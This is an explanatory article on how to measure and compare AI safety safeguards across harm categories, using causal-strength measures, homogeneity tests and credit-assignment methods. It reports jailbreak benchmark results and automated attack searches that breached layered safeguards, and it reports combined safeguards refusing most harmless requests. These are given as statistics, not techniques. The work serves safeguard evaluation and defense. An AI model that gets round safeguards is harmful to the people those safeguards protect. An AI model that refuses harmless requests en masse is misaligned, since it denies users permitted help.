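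Half of the students saw one study in which medicine A raised the number of patients with headaches from 16 to 22 out of 24, and another in which A and B together raised it from 0 to 18. The generative power was 75% in both studies, although ΔP was 25 points in the first and 75 in the second. Eighteen of these 25 students said that B did not cause headaches. The other 25 saw two studies in which treatment gave six more patients headaches, so ΔP stayed the same while power changed. Only five of them said that B did not cause headaches. Most students therefore treated a change in power, rather than a change in ΔP, as evidence that B caused headaches.

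In a second experiment, 30 students saw three studies of one medicine and said whether it worked the same way in all of them or interacted with something that varied. For every student, ΔP was 25 points in one study, 50 in another and 75 in the third. Five of the 15 students who saw power stay at 75% reported an interaction, compared with 13 of the 15 who saw it vary. If students had judged by whether the odds ratio stayed constant, the group that saw constant power should have reported more interactions, because the odds ratio changed between their studies. It was infinite in all three studies for the other group, whose baselines were always zero.

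Liljeholm and Cheng also argue that expecting ΔP to stay the same would be incoherent. A medicine that gives headaches to 75 more patients in every 100 can't do that in a group where two thirds already have headaches. Someone who thought of its strength as ΔP would have to conclude, before any test, that the medicine interacts with something in that group.

Whatever students believe, the same argument applies to a filter that removed the same number of percentage points of harm in every category. Its chance of stopping a harmful reply would have to depend on how much harm the category had, so it would not be acting independently of the other causes.

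### Strength and confidence

Some of the puzzling ratings may reflect people's confidence that a cause had any effect, not how strong they thought it was. Griffiths and Tenenbaum treat these as separate questions. ΔP and power both estimate strength, assuming an effect exists. ΔP is the best-fitting estimate if each cause adds a fixed amount to the probability of the outcome, and power is the best-fitting estimate if causes act independently. Neither depends on the number of cases, so two rats in eight count the same as 200 in 800.

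To measure the evidence that an effect exists, Griffiths and Tenenbaum propose a quantity they call causal support:

causal support = log [ P(data, if the cause has an effect) / P(data, if it has none) ]

The strength of the effect is unknown, so the upper probability is an average over all possible strengths. For the vaccines that did nothing, we can calculate the ratio inside the brackets by assuming beforehand that all background disease rates and all preventive powers from 0 to 100% are equally likely.

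| Disease rate in both groups | Mean rating | Evidence from the 16 records |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 1.4 to 1 for an effect |
| 25% | 48 | 1.4 to 1 against |
| 50% | 34 | 2 to 1 against |
| 75% | 23 | 3 to 1 against |
| 100% | 9 | 9 to 1 against |

When every rat falls ill, the vaccine has failed in all eight chances to prevent the disease. At a baseline of 25%, only about two of the vaccinated rats would have fallen ill without the vaccine, so the records provide little evidence of whether it works. Students rating their confidence had good reason to be less dismissive at the lower baseline. The outcome-density bias may therefore be partly a reasonable response to weak evidence. It would still be a mistake to read a mean rating of 48 as a sign that the vaccine prevents about half of all cases.

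Causal support also explains why participants in Lober and Shanks's study rated three summaries differently when all three had a ΔP of 40 points. The outcome rose from 0 to 12 cases in 30 in one summary, from 12 to 24 in another, and from 18 to 30 in the third. Participants rated the middle one lowest, which neither ΔP nor power can explain. A difference of 12 cases is stronger evidence of an effect when one of the rates is 0% or 100%, because chance causes less variation near the ends of the scale. Lober and Shanks thought that the dip "probably should not be given undue weight".

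Support is a poor measure of how well an intervention works, because it grows with the size of the test. With enough prompts, an evaluator could be almost certain that a filter has an effect even if it stops only 2% of harmful replies. Griffiths and Tenenbaum give the example of smoking and lung cancer, where one estimate of ΔP is about 0.00083, although nobody doubts that the relationship is real and important. Support doesn't explain Liljeholm and Cheng's results either. It rose and fell with ΔP in their studies, so it could not have been what the students expected to stay constant.

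Language models can also rate useless treatments as effective. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients in which a treatment made no difference to the outcome. The models rated its effectiveness from 0 (no effect) to 100 (total effectiveness). The mean rating was 76 for GPT-4o-Mini, 41 for Claude-3.5-Sonnet and 33 for Gemini-1.5-Pro. GPT-4o-Mini never gave the correct answer of zero, and the other two gave it 4.6% and 20.5% of the time.

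Carro and colleagues did not test people on the same lists. They note that the models may avoid the ends of a rating scale, which would raise every score. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures may not apply to current models. An evaluator who wants a model to summarize safety results could first give it a few tables in which the intervention has no effect.

### What readers ought to judge

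How people judge an intervention doesn't determine which measure is right. Buehner, Cheng and Clifford say that most researchers in the field accept power as the correct standard for inferring causal strength. Their dispute with Lober and Shanks was about whether people follow that standard. Even if every student had answered with ΔP, a vaccine that stopped all cases at a baseline of 25% would have been just as effective.

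How much the baseline should matter depends on what the reader wants to know. Pearl derives ΔP as the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient for an outcome. For an intervention that never causes harm, this is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt would produce a harmful reply without the intervention and a harmless one with it. Preventive power is the same chance calculated only over prompts that would produce a harmful reply without the intervention.

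An operator choosing where to use a filter should therefore consider the baseline, but an engineer judging the filter itself should not. Neither should judge a filter by the treated harm rate alone, or take a lack of evidence as a sign that the filter works.

Evaluators can help by stating which prompts or replies a percentage refers to. "The filter reduced harm by 10%" could describe a fall from 20% to 10% or from 20% to 18%. "With the filter, 90% of replies were harmless" is accurate for category B, but it draws attention to the treated rate, which people already weigh too heavily. A clearer report would give the counts first and then use the kind of question that worked in the headache experiment:

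- Without the filter, 200 of 1,000 prompts produced a harmful reply. With it, 100 did.
- For every 100 harmful replies without the filter, there were 50 fewer with it.

The wording "50 fewer" shows that this is a net figure, so it remains correct even though 30 category B prompts began to produce harm. A separate sentence should give the uncertainty, so that readers don't mistake a large effect for a well-supported one. The 95% interval for the reduction, calculated from the prompt-by-prompt results for category B, is about 40% to 58%.

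Ratings varied widely for the vaccine tested where there was no disease. This is another reason to say when a test could not measure the share prevented, since readers who see only "0%, then 0%" have to guess whether it could.

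## Does an effect found in one category hold in another?

The students in Liljeholm and Cheng's experiments expected a medicine's causal power to stay the same from one study to the next. Evaluators can check whether a safety intervention behaves that way. Suppose an evaluator has tested the intervention in the constructed example only in category B, where harm fell from 20% to 10%, and knows the baselines in A (4%) and C (80%). The prediction for those two categories depends on which measure the evaluator assumes is constant:

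| Measure assumed constant | Value in B | Predicted harm rate in A | Predicted harm rate in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | −10 points | −6% (impossible) | 70% |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 2% | 40% |
| Odds ratio | 0.44 | 1.8% | 64% |
| *Actual harm rate* | | *1%* | *60%* |

The difference fails in A because the baseline there is too low. Colnet and colleagues warn that a difference can carry over only to baselines at least as large as the difference itself. The odds ratio comes closest in both categories, but the numbers are invented, and a real filter could follow another pattern. The odds ratio and the relative reduction give almost the same answer in A, so an evaluator needs categories where harm is common to tell them apart.

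### Testing for a constant effect

Statisticians check whether an effect is constant with a test of homogeneity. The evaluator first chooses a scale, which can be the difference, the logarithm of the ratio of harm rates (for the relative reduction) or the logarithm of the odds ratio. On that scale, each category i has an effect dᵢ with a standard error sᵢ. The evaluator averages the effects, giving more weight to the precise ones, and adds up the squared distances from the average d̄:

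Q = Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / sᵢ²

If the true effect is the same in every category, Q should be close to the number of categories minus one. With three categories, it would exceed 6.0 by chance only 5% of the time. In the constructed example, Q is 73.6 for the difference, 21.1 for the relative reduction and 2.9 for the odds ratio. The regression tests had already ruled out a constant relative reduction but not a constant odds ratio, and the Q of 73.6 rules out a constant difference too.

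Failing to rule out a constant effect is weak evidence that the effect is constant. If the evaluator had tested 100 prompts per category and found the same harm rates, each Q would be a tenth as large. Q for the relative reduction would be 2.1, too small to rule out a constant effect, even though the reductions would still be 75%, 50% and 25%.

Q also depends on the standard errors, so it doesn't show how much the effects vary in practical terms. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) suggests measuring this, on any scale, by the smallest proportion of people whose outcomes would have to switch for a study to agree with the overall estimate. An evaluator can count replies instead of people. About 27 of the 3,000 replies given with the intervention would have to switch between harmful and harmless for every category to match the best single odds ratio, compared with 84 for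 the best single relative reduction. No amount of switching could make every category match the best single difference, because category A would need a negative number of harmful replies.

### Noise that looks like a trend

Evaluators may also want to plot each category's effect against its baseline. This plot can show a trend where there is none, because the effect is calculated from the same measured baseline.

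Suppose the true rate of harmful outputs falls from 20% to 10% in every category, and the evaluator tests 100 prompts in each. By chance, one category has a measured baseline of 24% and another has 16%. If both have a measured treated rate of 10%, the first seems to have improved by 14 points and the second by 6. On a plot, the intervention appears to work better where harm is more common, although the true rates are the same in every category. If the errors in the two rates are independent, the correlation between ΔP and the measured baseline is about −0.8. Using more prompts per category brings the points closer together but doesn't change the correlation.

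Switching to another measure doesn't help. The relative reductions in these two categories would be 58% and 38%, and the odds ratios would be 0.35 and 0.58. On all three scales, a baseline that is too high by chance makes a safeguard look more effective. If an intervention increases harm, a baseline that is too low by chance makes the increase look larger.

The problem is small when the true baselines are far apart, as in the constructed example, where they range from 4% to 80% with errors of about one point. When the baselines are closer together, the evaluator can randomly split each category's prompts into two halves and plot the effect measured in one half against the baseline measured in the other. Errors in the plotted baseline then don't affect the measured effect. They still make any real trend look flatter, so for small categories a statistical model that treats both true rates as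 unknown is better.

### Eleven hazards under attack

The largest recent set of results by category comes from a test of attacks, not safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured how often eight openly available models gave unsafe responses to 24 prompts in each of 11 hazard categories. They then rewrote the same prompts as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and measured the rate again. They report the increase in percentage points and call it the resilience gap. Because an attack raises the rate of harm, the matching causal power is the generative one, the increase divided by the share of responses that were safe before the attack. The last two columns here are calculated from the published rates:

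| Hazard | Unsafe before attack | Unsafe under attack | Gap (points) | Ratio of rates | Generative power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 10.7 | 15.3% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 | 4.9 | 14.7% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 | 2.8 | 10.1% |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 | 2.3 | 10.3% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 | 2.3 | 12.7% |
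| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 | 1.7 | 9.4% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 | 1.6 | 10.0% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 | 1.1 | 2.3% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 | 1.2 | 5.0% |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 | 1.2 | 3.5% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 0.9 | none (harm fell) |

None of the measures is stable across hazards. Even excluding sexual content, generative power varies by a factor of nearly seven, and the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 10.7. The highest ratio, for violent crimes, is also the least reliable. Each hazard had 192 responses before the attack, and only three of those for violent crimes were unsafe (1.56%). If the responses were independent, the true baseline could be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.5%. The ratio would then be between about 4 and 50, while generative power would only range from 13% to 16%.

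Maple and colleagues note that a hazard with a high baseline has less room to rise. They also suggest that attacks had the most refusals to bypass on the hazards that models refused most often. Neither point explains much of the variation. Generative power already adjusts for the available room, yet it varies almost as much as the gap does. For every hazard, between 80% and 98% of responses were safe before the attack, which left plenty of room to rise.

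To compare the measures fairly, we can give each one a single value that reproduces the overall unsafe rate under attack, 18.65%, then use it to predict the rate for each hazard from its baseline. The average error is 4.0 points for constant generative power, 4.4 for a constant gap, 7.1 for a constant odds ratio and 7.7 for a constant ratio of rates. But ignoring the baselines and predicting 18.65% for every hazard gives an average error of only 2.2 points. The rates under attack were fairly similar across hazards, so the hazards with the lowest baselines almost inevitably had the largest gaps.

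Some of the pattern may come from how Maple and colleagues ran the test. The correlation between gap and baseline is −0.91, and noise in the baselines would account for about a sixth of the relationship if the responses were independent. It probably accounts for more, because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. The selection of prompts also matters. Maple and colleagues kept only prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models in an earlier screening, then favored those that most models had answered safely. Every selected prompt therefore had an unsafe rate of at least 17% in the screening, but the average in the test was 11%. Differences between the models could explain the drop, but so could chance, since prompts selected for a noisy result usually give a less extreme one the next time.

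The judge may have made the rates look more similar than they were, because frequent false alarms in every category pull different true rates closer together. It flagged as unsafe 37.9% of the responses that people had labeled safe. The generative powers in the table are also averages over models, so opposite effects partly cancel. The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models but negative for three of the five larger ones.

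In the table, the rates for intellectual property and for suicide and self-harm both started at 14.06%, but the first rose to 22.66% and the second to 16.05%. Because the starting rates were the same, the effect differs between the two categories whichever measure is used. With only 24 prompts per hazard, the difference could partly reflect which prompts Maple and colleagues chose.

### Safeguards tested by category

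Guardrails are a clearer example of effects that differ even when baselines are equal. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on safe and unsafe examples from eight domains and reported each one's recall, the share of unsafe examples it flagged. If a system blocked everything the guardrail flagged, recall would be the relative reduction from a baseline of 100% in every domain. WildGuard flagged 90.2% of the unsafe examples based on the GDPR, the European privacy law, but only 50.3% of those about generating code. LlamaGuard 4 flagged 75.9% in cybersecurity but 3.4% for the GDPR. Because the baselines are equal, these effects differ on any scale.

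For a safeguard with different baselines, there is a test of activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it processes a prompt. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, developed a version called CAM-Steer. It estimates how close the internal state is to those that unsafe examples produce in each of seven harm categories, then rotates it towards the states that safe examples produce. They tested it on three models with 200 prompts per category, and another model judged the responses. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the published safety scores converted to harm rates:

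| Category | p0 | p1 | ΔP | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 11.5% | 2.0% | −9.5 points | 83% | 0.16 |
| Self-harm | 13.5% | 3.0% | −10.5 points | 78% | 0.20 |
| Privacy | 23.0% | 8.0% | −15.0 points | 65% | 0.29 |
| Hate | 28.5% | 9.5% | −19.0 points | 67% | 0.26 |
| Financial | 37.5% | 9.0% | −28.5 points | 76% | 0.16 |
| Drugs | 39.5% | 7.0% | −32.5 points | 82% | 0.12 |
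| Violence | 39.5% | 12.5% | −27.0 points | 68% | 0.22 |

The relative reduction stays between 65% and 83%, while the largest difference in harm rate is more than three times the smallest. If an effect were constant across the seven categories, Q would exceed 12.6 only 5% of the time. Q is 45.5 for the difference, 5.7 for the relative reduction and 6.3 for the odds ratio, so either the relative reduction or the odds ratio could be constant. If we predict each category's treated harm rate from the other six, the average error is 2.0 points with the relative reduction, 2.1 with the odds ratio and 9.1 with the difference. Ignoring the baselines gives an error of 3.3 points, so knowing the baseline helps here, unlike in the MLCommons data.

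There is less evidence for any constant effect in the other two models. On Qwen3-8B, CAM-Steer prevented 80% of the harm on hate and privacy but only 32% on violence, and Q exceeds 12.6 on all three scales. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the relative reduction was between 40% and 67% in six categories, but some had fewer than ten harmful responses to begin with. In the seventh, self-harm, harmful responses rose from one to two.

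Even the Llama results are hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues set a separate maximum rotation for each category. The intervention therefore differs somewhat between categories, and this tuning could have made its effects more or less similar. Simpler steering methods had effects that varied more across categories on the same model. One that always adds the same kind of correction prevented 74% of the harm on privacy and 17% on sexual content.

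Wang and colleagues also tested CAM-Steer on Qwen3-8B with seven categories for which they had built no steering directions. This is close to the situation an operator faces when a new kind of request appears. The harm rate fell from 13.6% to 6.2% in the original seven categories, a relative reduction of 54%, but only from 5.9% to 4.4% in the new ones, a reduction of 25%. Applying the original relative reduction to the new categories would have predicted a rate of 2.7%, and applying the original odds ratio would have predicted 2.6%. Subtracting the original difference in percentage points would have given a negative rate. The reduction in the new categories is uncertain, but its 95% interval, from a 3% increase in harm to a 46% reduction, excludes 54%.

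*SafeSteer* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025), an earlier steering study, reported harm rates for three categories with much higher baselines. On Llama-3-8B, unsafe responses fell from 80%, 87.5% and 92.5% to zero, a relative reduction of 100% in each category. However, these were the best results from several settings, and scores for the coherence of the responses fell by a third or more. A safeguard can reduce harm equally in every category because it damages every response. SafeSteer was far less consistent when Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even though they supplied the correct category for each prompt. It reduced harmful responses about hate by 68%, but harmful responses about sexual content rose from 11.5% to 24.5%.

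### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have far more data on this question because they often run many trials of similar treatments in groups with different baseline risks. In *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic* (2002), Deeks used a sample of 114 meta-analyses, which combine the results of such trials, to study how benefit changed with baseline risk. For treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome, the absolute benefit was largest in the trials with the highest baseline rates. A constant relative reduction would produce this pattern, but noise in the baselines can too, so the trend alone doesn't prove that the relative reduction is constant.

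Other surveys have counted how often tests of homogeneity give a significant result. In *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele report that these tests usually reject a constant difference more often than a constant ratio. The difference may vary more between trials, but they object that the tests may simply be better at detecting variation on one scale than on another. The smaller version of the constructed example, with 100 prompts per category, shows how this could happen. Neither the difference nor the relative reduction is constant there, but Q is 7.4 for the difference and 2.1 for the relative reduction, so the test would detect only the variation in the difference.

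A 2015 article set out the argument in full. According to UNC's lecture slides *Lesson9 Non uniform treatment effects* (2019), the article showed that the test can be more powerful for the difference in some cases and for the odds ratio in others. It also found no clear way to compare the amount of variation on different scales. Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) agreed about the tests but replied that the article had left out the theoretical reasons for expecting the odds ratio to vary less.

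*The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) gives a theoretical argument based on geometry. It considers every possible combination of baseline and treated rates in two groups. The combinations in which both groups have the same effect form a surface, and this surface is smaller for the difference in rates than for the ratio of rates or the odds ratio. Rates picked at random are therefore less likely to give the two groups nearly equal differences than nearly equal ratios or odds ratios. According to the paper, however, this matters in practice only if all combinations are equally likely, which may not be true of real trials.

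In *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, Linbo Wang (2022) also finds the theoretical case unsatisfactory. Any odds ratio is possible at any baseline between 0% and 100%, but a fall of 10 points is possible only if the baseline is at least 10%. According to Wang, the arguments against the difference reflect the fact that the baseline limits its possible values but not those of the odds ratio. The baseline is easy to interpret, but researchers could use another quantity to describe the rates, and that choice could favor a different measure.

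The medical evidence therefore gives some support for using the relative reduction when a treatment prevents harm. It gives less support than it first seems to for the claim that absolute differences vary most. It can't settle the question for language models, because a filter may not behave the way a drug does.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Existing AI evaluations compare categories that differ in both subject and baseline, so nobody can tell which of the two caused a difference in effect. A better experiment would test one safeguard, with the same settings, in many categories, perhaps 20. Within each category, the evaluators would vary the baseline while keeping the subject the same. For example, they could add the safeguard to several versions of a model that had gone through different amounts of safety training.

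Researchers could also vary the baseline by rewording the requests, as Karne did. Either method could change how many of the harmful replies the safeguard can stop, which would break the conditions that Huitfeldt and colleagues set for a stable relative reduction. A result that held under both methods would be more convincing than one that depended on only one of them.

Evaluators would need some categories with high baselines to tell whether the relative reduction or the odds ratio carries over better. At a baseline of 80%, the relative reduction and odds ratio from category B would predict rates of 40% and 64%, which are easy to tell apart. At a baseline of 40%, they would predict 20% and 23%, and telling them apart would take at least 1,000 responses. At 4%, they would predict 2.0% and 1.8%, and evaluators would need about 24,000 responses for the gap to be twice the standard error. This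 is why the Llama results, which had no baseline above 40%, couldn't separate the two measures.

The evaluators would then set aside a few categories and use the rest to estimate one value for each measure. They would use that value and the baseline in each held-out category to predict the category's harm rate with the safeguard. They would repeat this until every category had been held out once. The best measure would be the one with the smallest average error in percentage points. Scoring predictions avoids the dispute about the power of the tests, because the evaluators use every measure to predict the same harm rates. They should decide beforehand how to score impossible predictions, such as a negative rate.

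The comparison should also include a prediction that ignores the baseline, which beat every measure on the MLCommons data. If the relative reduction predicted best for several output filters, engineers would have good reason to apply another output filter's measured relative reduction to new categories. If no measure beat the prediction that ignored the baseline, they would have to test the safeguard separately in every category that mattered.

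## How much credit is due to one safeguard among several?

Most models already refuse many harmful requests, so a guardrail's measured effect depends on the model behind it. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) put the same guardrail in front of two models and sent both the same 100 harmful requests. The harm rate fell from 6% to zero on Qwen3-VL-8B, which refuses most such requests on its own, and from 60% to 2% on Pixtral-12B. The guardrail prevented six harmful replies with Qwen and 58 with Pixtral, although the relative reduction was close to 100% for both.

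### Two safeguards at once

The formula for one preventive cause extends to two. Let p0 be the harm rate with neither safeguard, and let a and b be the preventive powers of safeguards A and B. With both in place, a harmful reply requires the background to produce harm (probability p0), A to miss it (1 − a) and B to miss it (1 − b). If the three are independent, their probabilities multiply:

p1 = p0 × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

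Adding B multiplies the harm rate by 1 − b whether or not A is already present, so B's relative reduction is b in both cases. The probability difference from adding B is smaller when A is present, because there is less harm left to prevent.

Suppose each of two safeguards misses 20% of harmful outputs. If the misses are independent, 4% get past both. The first safeguard stops 80 of every 100 harmful outputs, and the second stops 16 of the remaining 20.

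People seem to find this rule natural. In *Assessing Interactive Causal Influence* (2004), Novick and Cheng showed students nine patients with headaches. One medicine prevented the headache in six of them and another in three. The students then predicted how many would have a headache after taking both. The product rule gives 9 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2, while adding the two differences gives zero. Across four such problems, some with medicines that caused headaches, 37 of 40 students gave the product rule's answer and one added the differences.

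### When the product rule fails

Novick and Cheng treat an interaction between two causes as a departure from this rule. If pA and pB are the harm rates with only A and only B, the rate to expect with both is:

expected rate = pA × pB / p0

If the observed rate is lower, the combination prevents harm beyond what the two safeguards prevent separately. Its preventive power is (expected − observed) / expected. If the observed rate is higher, the combination has a generative power of (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). These are the formulas for a single cause, with the expected rate as the baseline. (In a regression with a log link, the interaction between A and B is zero exactly when the product rule holds.)

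Now suppose that 10% of harmful outputs defeat both safeguards, and that each safeguard independently misses one ninth of the rest. Each still misses 20% in total, since 10% + 90%/9 = 20%. But the share that gets past both is

10% + 90% × 1/9 × 1/9 = 11%

instead of 4%. The second safeguard reduces harm from 20% to 11%, so its relative reduction falls from 80% alone to 44% when added to the first.

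Using both safeguards together doesn't create harm, but Novick and Cheng's formula gives the combination a generative power of about 7%, which taken literally would mean that it does. Novick and Cheng warn that an apparent interaction can come from a third factor that affects how both causes work. Here, that factor is whether an output belongs to the difficult 10%. If the evaluator analyzes the difficult outputs and the others separately, the product rule holds in each group.

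An evaluator can also describe the overlap as a correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this formula, where m and n are the shares of cases that the two safeguards miss:

share missed by both = m × n + ρ × √(m(1 − m) × n(1 − n))

The correlation ρ is zero if the misses are independent, and it is 0.44 in the example. When two safeguards miss equally often, the second one's relative reduction is the reduction it achieves alone multiplied by 1 − ρ, which here is 80% × 0.56 = 44%. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, correlation makes a second safeguard less useful, but the safeguard still helps if it blocks anything the first one misses.

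### Refusals emitted and harm prevented

When a guardrail screens requests to a model that also refuses some itself, the published safety figure combines the effects of both. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by counting each kind of refusal. Their guardrail, WildGuard, replaces a blocked reply with a fixed message, and the request never reaches the model. They counted those messages by exact match, then used a judge to count the model's own refusals among the remaining replies. The guardrail's share is the number of blocks divided by the number of blocks and model refusals combined. Evaluators can calculate this from responses they have already stored.

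The test used two models, two rewordings of each request and 100 requests per combination. The guardrail's share depended on what text it received:

- **0%:** The request reached the model through a channel that WildGuard does not read. WildGuard blocked nothing, so every refusal came from the model.
- **41–45%:** WildGuard read the reworded request, as it would in a real service. It blocked 28 to 30 requests, and the model refused another 34 to 44.
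- **99%:** The evaluators gave WildGuard the original request, before rewording, which it would never receive in service. It blocked 98, leaving about one for the model to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues devised this analysis after collecting the data, so they registered its predictions and checked them on 20 new combinations, and the predictions held.

The share describes refusals that the system emits, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from the harm that the guardrail prevents. WildGuard gets credit for every request it blocks, including those that the model would have refused anyway. Measuring prevention requires the harm rate without the guardrail. The last column of this table is calculated from the published rates for the realistic setting:

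| Model and rewording | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail's share of refusals | Harm rate without it | Harm rate with it | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, first | 28 | 45% | 57% | 48% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B, second | 30 | 41% | 39% | 25% | 36% |
| Pixtral-12B, first | 28 | 44% | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Pixtral-12B, second | 30 | 41% | 51% | 31% | 39% |

The share of refusals barely changes across rows, but the share of harm prevented ranges from 16% to 39%. In the first row, 28 blocks prevented a net nine harmful replies. With only 100 requests per row, these figures are imprecise, and one of the four reductions in harm was not statistically significant.

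When WildGuard received the original requests, the harm rate fell to 1% in all four rows. The reduction was 38 to 59 percentage points, compared with 9 to 20 in the realistic setting. An evaluator who supplied the original requests by mistake would overstate the guardrail's effect by a factor of 2.5 to 6. Zhang and colleagues found that some evaluation software makes this mistake easy, but their audit did not find any published results inflated by it.

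### How much do real safeguards overlap?

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. One was a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and replies. The others were two text filters, two classifiers that read Vicuna's internal state, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that takes a majority vote over altered copies of the prompt. For each of 100 harmful behaviors, such as a request for a particular kind of dangerous instructions, an automated search tried to find a prompt that produced harmful output. They call a success a breach. They ran the search three times against each safeguard and three times without any.

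Without a safeguard, 74% of attempts succeeded. The guard model reduced this to 3%, and the majority vote reduced it to 65%. The other five safeguards left it between 72% and 75%, too close to the original rate to show an effect.

Excluding the guard model, the average correlation between breaches was 0.585 across the 15 pairs of the remaining six safeguards. It was similar, 0.62, between two searches with no safeguard. Some behaviors were easy to elicit and others were hard, whichever safeguard was in place, so the correlation between safeguards doesn't by itself show that they have the same weaknesses.

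Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the effect of difficulty by fitting a mixed-effects model with a term for each safeguard and one for each behavior. Behavior difficulty accounted for 69% of the variance in breaches on the log-odds scale. A behavior one standard deviation easier than average had about 15 times the average odds of a breach.

They then estimated in two ways how much of the correlation between safeguards came from difficulty. The first method adjusts for how often each behavior was breached with no safeguard. This lowers the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71% of it. The second method uses the fitted model to calculate what the correlation would be if difficulty were the only thing the safeguards had in common. The result is 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

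The first method probably removes too little, because with three searches per behavior, its measure of difficulty has only four possible values, zero to three breaches. The second depends on the assumption that difficulty follows a bell curve.

By either estimate, independence is a bad assumption for a mixed set of behaviors but a much better one for behaviors of similar difficulty. An evaluator could therefore apply the product rule separately to easy and hard behaviors and average the results. Some correlation would remain, and the data don't show whether it comes from weaknesses the safeguards share or from something else, such as the judge.

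The 71% is also specific to one model and one search method. It fell to 48% with a different search method, and to 34% on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily.

These correlations come from searches that found different prompts for different safeguards, but the formula with ρ describes two safeguards that receive the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also ran every safeguard on a common set of 800 prompts. Two safeguards had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither had blocked anything. On Llama-2, one internal-state classifier blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, so the breaches were almost the same as with no safeguard (a correlation of 0.965). Including a run with no safeguard reveals both problems.

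### Testing the safeguards together

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the combined system. With the six weaker safeguards in place, 57% of attempts succeeded. They compared this with the 47% of behaviors that had been breached in all six separate tests, and concluded that separate tests make a combined system look too safe.

Chance could explain much of that gap. Without any safeguard, two searches each succeed on 74% of behaviors, but with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only 67%. Counting only behaviors breached in both searches would show a seven-point improvement even though there was no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed found gaps of seven to nine points when they tested four pairs of safeguards.

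The evidence for an interaction is stronger in the refusals of harmless requests. Vicuna refused 8% of these by itself and 8% to 39% with a single safeguard added. If the safeguards caused refusals independently, the generative version of the product rule would predict a refusal rate of 68% for all seven together. (Alotaibi and Ahmed give 81%, but they count the model's own refusals seven times.) The combined system refused 83%, including 23 of the 100 requests that no single safeguard had caused Vicuna to refuse. By Novick and Cheng's formula, the combination had a generative power of 46%, meaning that it blocked nearly half of the harmless requests that independent safeguards would have let through.

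### Three ways to assign credit

An evaluator can credit a safeguard with the harm it prevents alone, the harm it prevents when added last, or the average harm it prevents across every order in which the safeguards could be added. We can calculate all three from Alotaibi and Ahmed's results if we treat the six weaker safeguards as one. The breach rate was 74% with no safeguard, 3% with only the guard model, 57% with the other six, and 2% with all seven.

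| | Alone | Added last | Averaged over orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 71 points | 55 points | 63 points |
| Other six together | 17 points | 1 point | 9 points |
| Sum | 88 points | 56 points | 72 points |

A safeguard's effect when measured alone predicts how much it would reduce harmful outputs on an otherwise unprotected model. This is useful to a developer choosing a first safeguard, or to an operator who wants to know how much protection would remain if the others failed. The two safeguards' separate effects add up to more than the 72 points that the whole system achieved, because both can stop some of the same breaches.

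Credit when added last instead measures how much worse the system would be without this safeguard. An operator deciding whether to keep paying for the six weaker safeguards should look at the one point they add, along with the harmless requests they block. An ordinary test that switches a filter on and off also measures this kind of credit, because the model's safety training stays in place.

An evaluator can divide the total among the safeguards by averaging each one's contribution over every order in which they could be added. The six weaker ones together prevent 17 points of harm if they come first and one point if they come second, for an average of nine. Economists call this average the Shapley value. The shares always add up to the total, so they are suitable for reporting how much each safeguard contributed. But an evaluator can't use them to predict the effect of adding or removing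 one. Calculating them also requires a test of every combination of safeguards, which means four tests for two safeguards and 128 for seven.

The relative reductions, however, were nearly equal. The six weaker safeguards prevented 23% of breaches alone and 22% when added to the guard model, as the product rule predicts. But the 22% reflects a drop from nine breaches to seven in 300 attempts, so the agreement may be due to chance.

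These figures all depend on the prompts in the test. With the other search method, 22% of attempts succeeded without a safeguard and 19% succeeded against the guard model alone, a relative reduction of only about 13%, compared with 96% in the first test. The system prompt that encourages refusal had shown no benefit in the first test, but in the second it cut the success rate from 22% to 7%.

Credit when added last can also mislead an operator who is considering removing several safeguards at once. If a system has two filters that always block the same requests, each gets zero credit because the other would block those requests anyway. The operator could safely remove either one, but removing both would let through everything they had been blocking.

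## When the judge makes mistakes

The worked examples so far assume that the judge labels every response correctly. Real judges miss some harmful responses and flag some harmless ones. Even if a judge makes these mistakes at the same rates in every category, the mistakes can make an intervention seem to work better in some categories than in others.

### From the true harm rate to the observed one

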